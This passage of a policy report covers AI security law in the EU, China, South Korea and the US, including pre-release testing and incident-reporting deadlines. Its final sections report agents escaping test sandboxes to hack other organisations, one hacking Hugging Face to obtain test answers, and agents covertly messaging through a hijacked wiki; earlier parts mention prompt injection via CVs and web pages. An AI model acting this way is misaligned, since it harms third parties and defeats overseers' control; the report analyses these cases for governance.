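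The CRA does not close this gap. It covers the installed app and the server software that the Irish company wrote for it, but the rented model is different because the Irish company neither designed nor commissioned it. Sorena, a compliance website, says the Commission's draft guidance treated such a service more like a third-party component. The Irish company would have to check the risks of using the model, but the American developer would not take on the CRA's product duties by renting it out.

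Model updates create another weak point. If the developer replaces the model in March, the Irish company's January tests don't cover the model its customers now use. ETSI recommends that developers test major updates as if they were new versions and help operators prepare, for example by offering previews. Since the standard is voluntary, the Irish company's contract should require advance notice of updates and allow it to stay on a tested version for a time.

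A larger gap appears if the retailer uses an ordinary office chatbot to rank applicants instead of buying the hiring tool. By giving the chatbot a high-risk purpose, the retailer becomes the provider of a high-risk system and must meet Article 15 itself. The chatbot's original provider would normally have to give the retailer technical documents, information about known weaknesses and access for testing. Under the revised Article 25, it doesn't have to do so if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn the chatbot into a high-risk system. A sentence in the terms of use might be enough, which would leave the retailer with a provider's duties but without the information it needs to fulfil them.

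The Irish company also has to duplicate some work for its hiring tool. The browser version and the app rely on the same model and server software, but the company can use its CRA declaration to satisfy Article 15's cybersecurity requirements only for the app. It has to show directly that the browser version complies with Article 15. It can reuse most of its tests, but it needs a separate legal argument for each version.

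The three companies may also repeat one another's tests. Some repetition is useful, because the American developer cannot test instructions and data that the Irish company adds later. But the companies gain little if all three try the same well-known attacks on the same model. EN 304 223 recommends that developers share their test findings with system operators, which would let each company focus on the parts it has changed.

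If the Irish company sold the tool only in Britain, neither EU law would apply to those sales. It could follow the British code voluntarily, but its binding security duties would come mainly from data protection law and customer contracts.

### The dispute over overlapping rules

Critics of these overlaps object that companies must test and document the same product several times, and that authorities may interpret similar duties differently. The EU has partly accepted this criticism. In the Digital Omnibus, it acknowledged that late standards and slow national preparations had made compliance "heavier than expected", and it moved AI in machinery out of most of the AI Act. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

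The official reply, given in the introduction to the Omnibus that the Commission proposed, is that the AI Act complements product law without duplicating it. The Act deals with problems specific to AI, such as bias, unpredictable behaviour and attacks on models. Companies can add these checks to the risk and quality procedures they already have. The Commission must also:

- publish guidelines on combining the procedures by 1 August 2027;
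- request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and product law together;
- specify by 2 August 2027 where existing product law already gives equal protection, so that companies need not meet certain AI Act requirements as well.

This reply is convincing about the purpose of the tests, because a conventional security check could find that the hiring tool's server is well protected and still miss the hidden instruction in a CV. It is less convincing about paperwork, because a company with a high-risk product may still need to prepare separate documents for two laws and answer to separate supervisors.

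Most of the promised relief is also for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The Irish company would benefit little, because its hiring tool is high-risk because of how it is used. The power to switch off duplicate AI Act requirements covers only certain product laws, and the CRA is not one of them. Orrick reports that the Commission may issue guidance on how the CRA and the AI Act fit together, but it has not promised a date. The Commission's guidance on monitoring high-risk systems after launch is not due until 2 September 2027, which would leave the company three months to use it before Article 15 applies.

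## Passing government reviews and purchasing conditions in China, South Korea and the United States

The Irish company in the last example tests its own hiring tool and declares that it complies with EU law. In China, a company must first pass a government review before it opens a chatbot to the public. South Korea places safety duties on developers whose training runs pass a computing threshold, but it does not approve models before release. The US federal government relies mainly on purchasing conditions and voluntary commitments from companies, although in June 2026 it also used export controls against two models.

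### China's review before a public launch

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover services that produce text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, and leave out models that a company uses only internally. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must assess its security and file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Most general chatbots fall into that group. The filing has four steps:

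1. The provider assesses its training data, its model and the safeguards around the service.
2. It sends the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration an assessment report, along with its user agreement, data-labelling rules, blocked keywords and test questions.
3. The provincial office checks the file and forwards it to the central agency.
4. If the central agency accepts the filing, the provider can open the service.

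A company that builds an app on another firm's filed model usually needs only a simpler local registration.

The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) sets out the figures for how well a model must perform, which the Measures do not include. This national standard, better known as GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, so it does not bind companies by itself. But according to its introduction, it supports filing, registration and testing, so a provider that wants its filing accepted has good reason to follow it. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* similarly described an earlier draft as a supporting document that made the Measures more specific.

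### The tests and pass marks

The standard lists 31 risks in training data and model answers. Eight fall under "socialist core values", ranging from inciting subversion to promoting pornography. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, and seven concern harm to other people's rights. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful answers, matter mainly in sensitive services such as medical information.

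To test for these risks, the assessor needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 for each risk in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the other risks. The assessor also needs two banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer.

| What the assessor tests | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
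| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Model answers, by hand | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Model answers, by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

A provider must also sample each data source before and after collecting from it, and reject the source if more than 5 per cent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy".

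The model may refuse no more than 15 of 300 questions that it should answer, including questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups. This limit stops a provider from passing with a model that refuses anything remotely sensitive. Providers also cannot reach the 90 per cent mark by filtering the model's output, because the standard defines model-generated content as the model's direct output, before any other processing.

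After launch, the provider still needs to update the question banks at least once a month and the keyword list at least once a week, and it must repeat its own assessment after an important model update.

### System security and content control

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and the standard uses it for two different jobs. One is to control what the model says. The other is to protect the system from attackers, for which the provider must:

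- audit its code and development tools for vulnerabilities;
- check the model regularly for backdoors;
- monitor inputs for injection attacks, data theft and adversarial attacks;
- separate the computers or networks used for training from those that serve users;
- keep backups and a plan for restoring the service.

The assessor judges content by checking samples against pass marks. For backdoors, the assessor reads the provider's technical plan and records of past checks, and for injection attacks, looks for a detection plan and monitoring logs. The published method does not require anyone to attack the model and count how often the attack works. A provider with a weak filter could therefore pass this part of the assessment on good paperwork, and one with excellent defences could still fail on content if 11 per cent of its model's answers were unacceptable.

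A Chinese filing shows that officials accepted the service, but much of what they examined is unrelated to whether an intruder could steal a foreign customer's data. The customer should not treat the filing as a security certificate.

The difference matters more for agents, which are models that act through tools such as email or a web browser. Suppose a hidden instruction in a web page causes an agent to forward a user's files to a stranger. Its reply, "Task complete", would pass all 31 content checks. A public generative AI service that works as an agent must still monitor for injection attacks, but the standard's pass marks measure answers and refusals, not actions.

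The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, does little to fill this gap. Its new article on AI commits the state to supporting research, computing infrastructure and training data, and to improving ethical rules, risk monitoring and security supervision. The article gives officials a legal basis for further rules but sets no test for models to pass. Providers' concrete duties under the law are older and more general, such as protecting each network according to its importance and keeping logs for at least six months.

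### South Korea's duties above a computing threshold

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, it sets transparency duties for generative and high-impact AI, safety requirements for the most advanced models, and wider governance duties for high-impact systems in sensitive fields. The safety requirements, in Article 32, depend mainly on how much computing power was used in training.

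The law firm Baker Botts puts the threshold for Article 32 of South Korea's AI Basic Act at 10^26 training operations, with additional risk-based criteria. The developer of a model above the threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, manage incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The threshold is ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would be subject to the EU's full security duty but not to Article 32.

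The high-impact duties depend instead on how a system is used. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out that one system can fall under both sets of rules. If the Californian developer whose model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train sold it in Korea as a hiring tool, the developer would probably have to meet both. The Act also applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market, and some foreign companies must appoint a representative in Korea.

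These duties are already law, but the ministry has mostly put off enforcing them. Yoo (2025), in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*, reported that the ministry rejected calls to suspend the duties and suspended fines instead. The US government's International Trade Administration describes a grace period of at least one year, during which the ministry will generally also defer investigations, except in cases of serious social harm such as loss of life or human-rights violations. Fines could begin in late January 2027 at the earliest.

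Even then, the fines will be small. Companies can be fined for failing to appoint a representative, disobeying a corrective order or refusing an inspection, according to Cooley (2026). Digital Watch's *South Korea sets the global standard for frontier AI regulation* gives the maximum as 30 million won, or about $20,000. By comparison, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million H200 hours at 40 per cent of the chip's dense 16-bit speed, which costs $140 million at an assumed $2 an hour.

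An IAPP article argued that the government had neutralised the Act by delaying its consequences and narrowing its reach, and quoted official documents that described the effect of the grace period as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". That description fits the fines but understates the Act's other effects. A developer above the threshold still has to create a risk-management process and send its results to the ministry, which will then know more about these models when it begins to enforce the Act. A corrective order may also matter more than a fine to a company that wants to keep selling in Korea.

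### American purchasing conditions

No federal statute sets general security requirements for AI models in the United States. Existing requirements either bind companies through contracts or depend on their consent.

| Measure | Who must comply | When |
|---|---|---|
| Defence AI security framework | Contractors whose contracts include it | Once the department writes it into its contract rules |
| FedRAMP | Cloud companies that serve federal agencies | Before an agency uses the service and for as long as it does |
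| NIST's catalogue of security controls | Federal agencies by law; suppliers through contracts | Already in force |
| NIST's AI overlays | Nobody, unless an agency or contract adopts them | On adoption |
| Federal testing before release | Nobody; developers volunteer | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners get access |
| White House Accord | Six companies, without legal force | Signed 29 September 2026; first deadlines 31 December |

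The defence framework comes from section 1513 of the defence act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025. The section orders the Pentagon to set cybersecurity and physical security requirements for the AI it buys, including model weights, source code and training data, and to apply them to companies that develop, deploy, store or host this AI. The framework must address insider threats, poisoned data, counterfeit parts, tampering and theft, and set stricter requirements for the most capable systems, which foreign intelligence services are most likely to attack.

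Congress told the Pentagon to build the new framework on existing rules, chiefly NIST's standards and the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which the Pentagon began adding to contracts in November 2025. The certification covers the protection of government information on contractors' computers, so a certified supplier could still leave its model weights exposed if they sit on a system that handles no such information. The new framework is meant to close that gap, but it binds a supplier only once the supplier's contract includes the requirement.

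FedRAMP already applies to civilian sales. Under its established process, a cloud company chooses a security tier based on the harm a breach could cause, an accredited assessor tests its controls, and the company keeps reporting on them after approval. The lowest tier has 156 controls and the highest has 410, covering matters such as logins, encryption and backups. Since August 2025, the programme has given priority to AI chat assistants for government staff. An agency learns little from FedRAMP approval, or from other conventional security checks, about whether a hidden instruction could mislead the model.

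The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, publishes the catalogue from which FedRAMP takes its controls. In August 2025, NIST proposed "overlays" that adapt the catalogue to AI by selecting the relevant controls and explaining how to apply them to a particular use. They would cover generative assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. For an agent, access control includes deciding which tools the model may use and whose permissions it uses. Companies don't have to follow an overlay unless a contract requires it, but agencies and the Pentagon can make one a purchasing condition without a new law from Congress.

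A government can also use its buying power to press a supplier to loosen its own safeguards. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes a critic who traces the US administration's feud with Anthropic to the developer's attempt to restrict military uses of its model, Claude. The government responded by calling Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label normally associated with suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit, and the two sides have fought over it in court.

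### Federal testing before release

US federal testing of unreleased models began with voluntary agreements. The blog post *CAISI is becoming the frontier-model checkpoint* (2026) reports that in May 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, as it already did with OpenAI and Anthropic.

President Trump added a second route on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It requires agencies to develop a classified test of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted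 partners. It can also work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model.

Events over the following weeks made the arrangement look less voluntary.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | The president signs the order |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department applies export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public loses access |
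| 26 June | OpenAI limits its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request |
| 8 July | Axios reports that the administration has approved a broad launch of GPT-5.6 |
| August | The administration finalises the testing framework but does not publish it |

The Brennan Center (2026) called the action against Fable a "chaotic federal ban" on foreign users. Anthropic has since released later Fable models to the public. According to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026), OpenAI said it did not want this kind of government access process to become the long-term default.

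The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing without a law, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The think tank opposes the administration, but the timing supports its reading, since OpenAI agreed to the request two weeks after Anthropic lost its public users.

However, Just Security argues that the government could not make such a licence mandatory without a new statute or an existing one that plausibly allowed it, and that courts would quickly block an attempt to do so. This argument is persuasive about the executive order, but export control law is an existing statute, and the Commerce Department used it to get a model withdrawn. A developer that declines the voluntary test therefore cannot be sure of keeping its product on sale, even though it has no licence to lose.

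Companies also have trouble finding out what the framework requires. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A month later, Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (2026) noted that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, since a developer could train a model to do badly on them, but secrecy is harder to justify for the threshold that triggers a review. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the tests classified and publishing a separate screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review.

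The framework also does not restrict an open model once its developer has released the weights, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). A source told Axios that the arrangement relies on companies wanting to stay in the government's "good graces", which Chinese developers have little reason to care about.

### The White House Accord

The most public American commitments are in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document that President Trump and six company leaders signed on 29 September 2026. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI. The December statement on deadlines lists SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which run many other companies' models in their data centres, did not sign the accord.

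The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the four "layers of controls and audits" that companies accepted:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. The controls cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and must ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
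2. **An internal team.** It checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** It independently assesses the same controls.
4. **A committee of independent directors.** It receives reports from the other three and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The wording about hacking followed real incidents. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission after reaching the internet from test environments. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar testing incidents.

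The Accord originally had no deadlines. The companies accepted the dates below after a meeting with the administration's AI task force. The dates come from *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to check that its models are safe |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
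| 31 December 2026 | Announce a dated roadmap for its technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene its committee of independent directors to review compliance |

Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. They will also start work a month before the minimum standards are due. Because those standards are internal, an auditor may end up checking whether a company follows rules it wrote itself, much as California's law does for weight security. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which could eventually give auditors firmer criteria.

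A company that misses a deadline breaks no law, because the Accord creates no regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The likely consequences are bad publicity and a worse relationship with the administration, which matters to companies that need export licences, federal contracts or a quick decision on their next model. A company that announced an audit that had not taken place might also face legal claims that it had misled customers or investors.

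### What prior review can find

Supporters of prior review expect it to catch faults before the public encounters them. China's test can catch frequent faults in content. A model that gave unacceptable answers to a fifth of the questions would almost certainly fail.

Rare faults are much harder to catch. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one in every 1,000 test questions, a sample of 1,000 has about a 63 per cent chance of producing that answer at least once. A single appearance counts as one failure, and the pass mark allows 100. The sample would almost never trigger a backdoor that responds only to a secret phrase. The difficulty of passing also depends on the questions, and the provider's own question bank is part of its filing. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, doubts that the standard's stricter measures are enforceable when Chinese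 companies release new models so quickly.

The American test examines one subject, cyberattacks, in more depth, and specialists at the NSA are well placed to run it, but its results are secret. The government's review delayed the broad launch of GPT-5.6 by about 12 days. The public does not know whether testers found a fault, whether OpenAI fixed one, or whether officials simply needed more time, so the delay is not evidence that the review made the model safer.

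Both systems can act too late to prevent an incident. Claude models entered other organisations' computer systems during testing, before a pre-release review had taken place or could help. Controls during training, such as the Accord's first layer, come early enough to prevent such incidents if the company applies them.

### Whether voluntary terms work without penalties

The case for voluntary terms is that they are quick. The six companies agreed on dates about two months after signing the Accord, while the EU took years to pass its AI Act and then postponed the high-risk rules. Engineers can also change an ineffective control without waiting for a legislature.

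In 2023, leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to protect model weights. In 2025, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about how they were keeping these commitments. The average score was only about half of the available points. For weight security it was 17 per cent, and 11 of the companies scored zero. Some companies may have had good security that they did not disclose, so the scores probably understate what they did, but most gave outsiders no way to check.

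The Accord improves on those commitments by naming an outside auditor and setting dates. By January, anyone will be able to see whether a company has announced an auditor and a roadmap. Outsiders will find it much harder to judge the quality of a company's internal standards, because the companies have not promised to publish those standards or the auditors' findings.

OpenAI's cooperation over GPT-5.6 is weak evidence that voluntary terms work without penalties, because the company had reason to fear a penalty. The government's informal power may secure compliance, but not predictably. A company cannot look up the penalty in advance or easily appeal it, and a company on good terms with the administration may feel little pressure.

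The Accord states that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense. One bill before Congress, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would require independent audits and security testing of the most advanced systems, according to Tech Policy Press. If it passed, the auditors that companies hire this month could end up checking compliance with the law, and Microsoft and Amazon could no longer avoid such requirements by declining to sign the Accord.

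## Reporting a security incident

Reviews and audits before launch will miss some weaknesses, so many laws also require companies to tell the authorities when something goes wrong. A company may have to report an event within 24 hours in the Netherlands but not have to report the same event in California. Some laws require a report as soon as an attacker exploits a flaw, others after a break-in, and others only once someone is hurt.

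### What makes an event reportable

| Event | Example | Rules that may require a report |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | A researcher finds a flaw in an app, with no sign that anyone has used it | Usually none; China is an exception |
| Exploited vulnerability | An intruder uses the flaw to get in | Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) |
| Security breach | The intruder copies customers' data or model weights | NIS2; data protection law if personal data is involved; the EU's code of practice for the most capable models |
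| Serious harm | Someone is injured as a result | EU AI Act; California's SB 53; New York's RAISE Act from 2027 |

Under the CRA, a vulnerability counts as "actively exploited" when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. According to the European Union's *Reporting obligations of manufacturers* (2024), the manufacturer must report such a vulnerability to the national cybersecurity response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, at the same time. It must also report severe incidents that affect a product's security, even if it has not found a flaw in the product.

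NIS2 covers "significant" incidents, including those that could cause severe disruption or financial loss but have not done so. For cloud companies, an incident is significant if a suspected malicious act compromises the confidentiality of stored data.

The AI Act sets a higher threshold. Its definition of a serious incident, quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), requires a result such as death, serious harm to health or property, or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure.

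### Deadlines and contents

The 24-hour and 72-hour limits below run from the same moment, so the second report is due two days after the first deadline.

| Rule | What starts the clock | First reports | Final report | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRA, exploited vulnerability | The manufacturer becomes aware | 24 and 72 hours | 14 days after a fix or workaround is available | Since 11 September 2026 |
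| CRA, severe incident | The manufacturer becomes aware | 24 and 72 hours | One month after the 72-hour report | Since 11 September 2026 |
| NIS2 | The operator becomes aware | 24 and 72 hours | One month after the 72-hour report | Yes, through national laws |
| AI Act, models with systemic risk | The provider learns of a serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | Code: 60 days after the incident is resolved | Yes |
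| AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider becomes aware | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | When the investigation is complete | In practice from December 2027 |
| British Bill | The operator becomes aware | 24 and 72 hours | – | No |
| SB 53 | The developer discovers the incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Optional amendment | Since 1 January 2026 |
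| RAISE Act | The developer determines, or has facts to reasonably believe, that an incident occurred | 72 hours; 24 hours for the same imminent risk | Optional amendment | From 1 January 2027 |
| China's incident-reporting measures | The operator discovers a "relatively major" incident or worse | 1 hour for critical infrastructure; 4 hours for most others | 30 days after the response ends | Since 1 November 2025 |

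EU regulators generally consider a company aware of an incident once a prompt first assessment gives it reasonable certainty that one occurred. The company may take a few hours to rule out a false alarm, but it cannot postpone the assessment to delay the reporting deadline. Similarly, under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the 72-hour reporting period can start when a developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident took place, even if its managers have not formally decided that one did.

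The early warnings under NIS2 and the CRA can be short. For an incident, the company states whether it suspects a malicious act and, under NIS2, whether other countries may be affected. The 72-hour report adds a first assessment of the damage and any available technical signs of the intrusion. The final report explains the probable cause and the repairs. The UK government's *Incident reporting* describes a similar pattern in Britain's Bill, with a "light-touch" first notice and a fuller second one. Data centres would also have to alert customers who may be affected, according to Mondaq's *UK to update cyber security regime with Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*.

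California requires much less detail. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a report to the state's Office of Emergency Services gives the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. In New York, a new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the same four items. Illinois will also require reports within 72 hours, but only from January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

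China's deadlines are the shortest. Its measures apply to network operators in the country and grade incidents by severity. Theft of personal data on more than a million people, for example, is a relatively major incident. Most private companies report to the provincial cyberspace office. They may first send basic facts about the system and the damage, and add the cause later.

### A theft of weights, hour by hour

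Suppose the Californian developer from the earlier example also runs a data centre near Amsterdam, from which it sells cloud access to its model. It has signed the EU's code of practice, and its main European office is in the Netherlands. Its customers are in the EU, Britain and New York, and some use an installed app. An intruder breaks in early on Monday 14 December 2026.

| Amsterdam time | What happens | Effect on reporting |
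|---|---|---|
| Monday 02:00 | An alarm shows a large transfer to an unknown address | The company must investigate, but no report is due yet |
| Monday 06:00 | Logs show that an outsider used an administrator's account to copy about 1 terabyte | The NIS2 clock starts |
| Monday 10:00 | Engineers identify the file as the model's weights | The code's five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches starts |
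| Monday 18:00 | The team finds that the intruder also read conversations containing customers' names | The 72-hour limit under EU and British data protection law starts |
| Tuesday 06:00 | – | NIS2 early warning due |
| Tuesday 11:00 | Engineers trace the break-in to an unknown flaw in the server software for the company's app | The CRA clock starts |
| Wednesday 11:00 | – | CRA early warning due |
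| Thursday 06:00 | – | Second NIS2 report due |
| Thursday 18:00 | – | Data protection reports due |
| Friday 11:00 | – | Second CRA report due |
| Saturday 10:00 | – | First report to the EU's AI Office due |

The NIS2 report goes to the Dutch authorities. The Netherlands was late to adopt the directive, and the reporting duties began there only on 15 August 2026, according to Clyde & Co's *Dutch Cybersecurity Act enters into force on 15 August 2026* (2026). If the company sends its second report on Thursday 17 December, the final NIS2 report is due by 17 January. The CRA's final report has no fixed date because its deadline depends on when a fix or workaround is ready.

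The CRA report is due because the flaw was in the developer's own product. If the intruder had entered through another firm's remote-login software, that firm would have to report the flaw once it knew of the attack. The developer should still warn that firm quickly, since its other customers may be exposed.

The duty to tell the AI Office is less certain for a developer that has not signed the code. It could argue that nobody has suffered a harm covered by the AI Act's definition. The Commission could reply that the theft of a valuable model is itself serious harm to property. Signatories treat exfiltration of weights as a reportable breach under the code, so the Californian company does not need to settle this question before Saturday.

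California does not require a report of this theft. Under SB 53, unauthorised access to model weights or their theft counts as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The 24-hour rule applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. The theft does not meet the law's property-damage test either, even if the weights are worth more than $1 billion, because the loss must come from specified conduct by the model, such as an unsupervised cyberattack, and here a person stole the file.

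The RAISE Act would not require a report in January either, because it uses the same definition. An earlier version, also published by the New York State Senate, covered theft of model weights if the theft gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. New York set a shorter deadline than California's but dropped its own broader trigger for reporting.

The British Bill is not in force, and China's measures do not apply if the company runs no network or service in China. Existing British law still requires the company to notify the Information Commissioner of a breach involving British customers' data, unless the breach is unlikely to put those customers at risk. Cloud companies covered by Britain's 2018 network security regulations must also report incidents that substantially affect their services within 72 hours.

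The company will have to send its first reports before it knows all the important facts. Suppose the intruder deleted some of the logs. On Tuesday morning the company could write that an outsider had access to the weights from about 01:30, that roughly 1 terabyte left the site, and that it does not yet know whether anyone else has received a copy. It should also say when it expects to know more. Saying there is "no evidence" of wider copying would mislead the authorities if the deleted logs were where that evidence would have been recorded.

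### What OpenAI reported in 2026

The Hugging Face attack shows how these rules work when the intruder is a model. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that the attack came from its own agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful, unreleased model. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) says that OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability in an isolated environment. The agents used an unknown flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

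O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI system acted on its own in ‘unprecedented’ hack* that OpenAI's chief executive called the hack "a significant security incident", but Arnold and Llerena doubted that state law required a report. Because no one was hurt, the only reporting category that could apply was the one for models that deceive their developer. That category also requires the deception to show a "materially increased catastrophic risk". A developer may be unable to judge that risk until it has investigated, although one purpose of a report is to prompt an investigation.

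OpenAI also told the EU's AI Office about the incident. Herbosch (2026) argued in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable under the AI Act but that future ones may not be. The relevant duties begin when a provider puts a model on the market, so GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement probably strengthened the case for reporting. An attack by an unreleased model alone would be harder to bring under the Act.

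A second OpenAI incident exposed a problem with detection. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* described how the company's agents took over a dormant website for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts there to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered the activity. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September and later filed an EU report, but the Commission would not say when, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI acted "without undue delay". A deadline that runs from discovery also does little to speed up reporting when a company fails to notice its own incident.

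Ordinary breaches fit existing laws better, but news of them can still take weeks to reach everyone affected. Fireworks, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, discovered a break-in on 6 October 2026. Hackers reached its development machines through a cloud supplier on 24 October (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). Fireworks notified affected customers and published an updated notice on 9 November. Notion, a workplace software company and one of those customers, then had to warn its own users. The attackers had read chat transcripts from fewer than 1 per cent of Notion workspaces (Arghire, 2026, *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack*).

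The US government has begun to deal with incidents caused by models. In October 2026, its AI task force said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and three federal agencies published voluntary reporting practices. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that these practices define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's limits, even if no outsider is affected. The definition excludes cases where an agent obeys an attacker's hidden instruction.

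The agencies also want reports of near-misses, which reveal weaknesses before they cause damage. But the practices are voluntary, and no statute supports the task force's demand. Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report model theft and loss of control even when nobody has been harmed. They suggest a simple notice first and a fuller report after the company has dealt with the emergency. This rule would have covered the theft in Amsterdam without requiring engineers to write a full report while the intruder might still be inside.

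### One reporting point

In the Amsterdam example, the company has to report to at least five authorities in six days. Bird & Bird's *Digital Omnibus package* says EU laws often require similar but not identical information, on different forms and timetables. Staff may spend time rewriting the same account when they could be stopping the intruder.

In November 2025, the Commission proposed a single online entry point, run by ENISA, where companies would submit incident reports required under several EU laws. The platform would pass the reports to the relevant national authorities. The proposal would also extend the deadline for reporting personal-data breaches from 72 to 96 hours and limit the reporting duty to breaches likely to pose a high risk. Member states were still commenting in March 2026, when Germany said it had not finished its review (Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital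 omnibus)* (2026)).

The proposal would remove less work than its name suggests. It covers NIS2 and data protection reports but not AI incidents, according to Telefónica's *Regulatory Simplification*. The Californian company would therefore still need to contact the AI Office and the British regulator separately. *EU single portal faces battle to unify cyber incident reporting* also reports warnings from financial firms that one portal would not necessarily simplify their duties. Common definitions and deadlines would save more effort than a shared website, but would require changing the underlying laws.

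The CRA already has a platform of this kind, which opened on 11 September 2026. After the launch, cyberresilienceact.eu noted that the platform's 72-hour counter started when a company sent its early warning, whereas the legal deadline runs from when the company becomes aware of the incident. A company that sent the warning after 20 hours and relied on the counter could file its next report 20 hours late.

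Collecting reports in one place also creates a target. The CRA requires manufacturers to report exploited flaws even if they haven't fixed them yet, so a thief who broke into the platform could find working ways into many products. A leak would reveal each flaw to more people than the attackers who already know about it. China's rules create a greater risk. Since 2021, they have required makers of network products to report vulnerabilities to the industry ministry within two days, even if nobody has exploited them. Foreign companies may reasonably worry that Chinese intelligence services could use these flaws before they are fixed.

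As a safeguard, the CRA lets a national response team delay sharing a report with its counterparts in exceptional cases, under conditions that the European Commission specified in December 2025. Another safeguard is that publicly known flaws reported under the law enter the EU's vulnerability database only after a fix or other protective measure is available, and with the manufacturer's agreement (European Union, 2024). That wait could be long for AI models, which are harder to repair than ordinary software.

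Companies also have reason to say little at first because a candid report could help someone sue them. Reporting a serious incident under the AI Act is not an admission of wrongdoing, the Commission has said, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. California and New York exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. Neither measure guarantees that a report will stay out of court. A first notice limited to confirmed facts gives hackers and opposing lawyers less to use.

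## How breaches are investigated and punished

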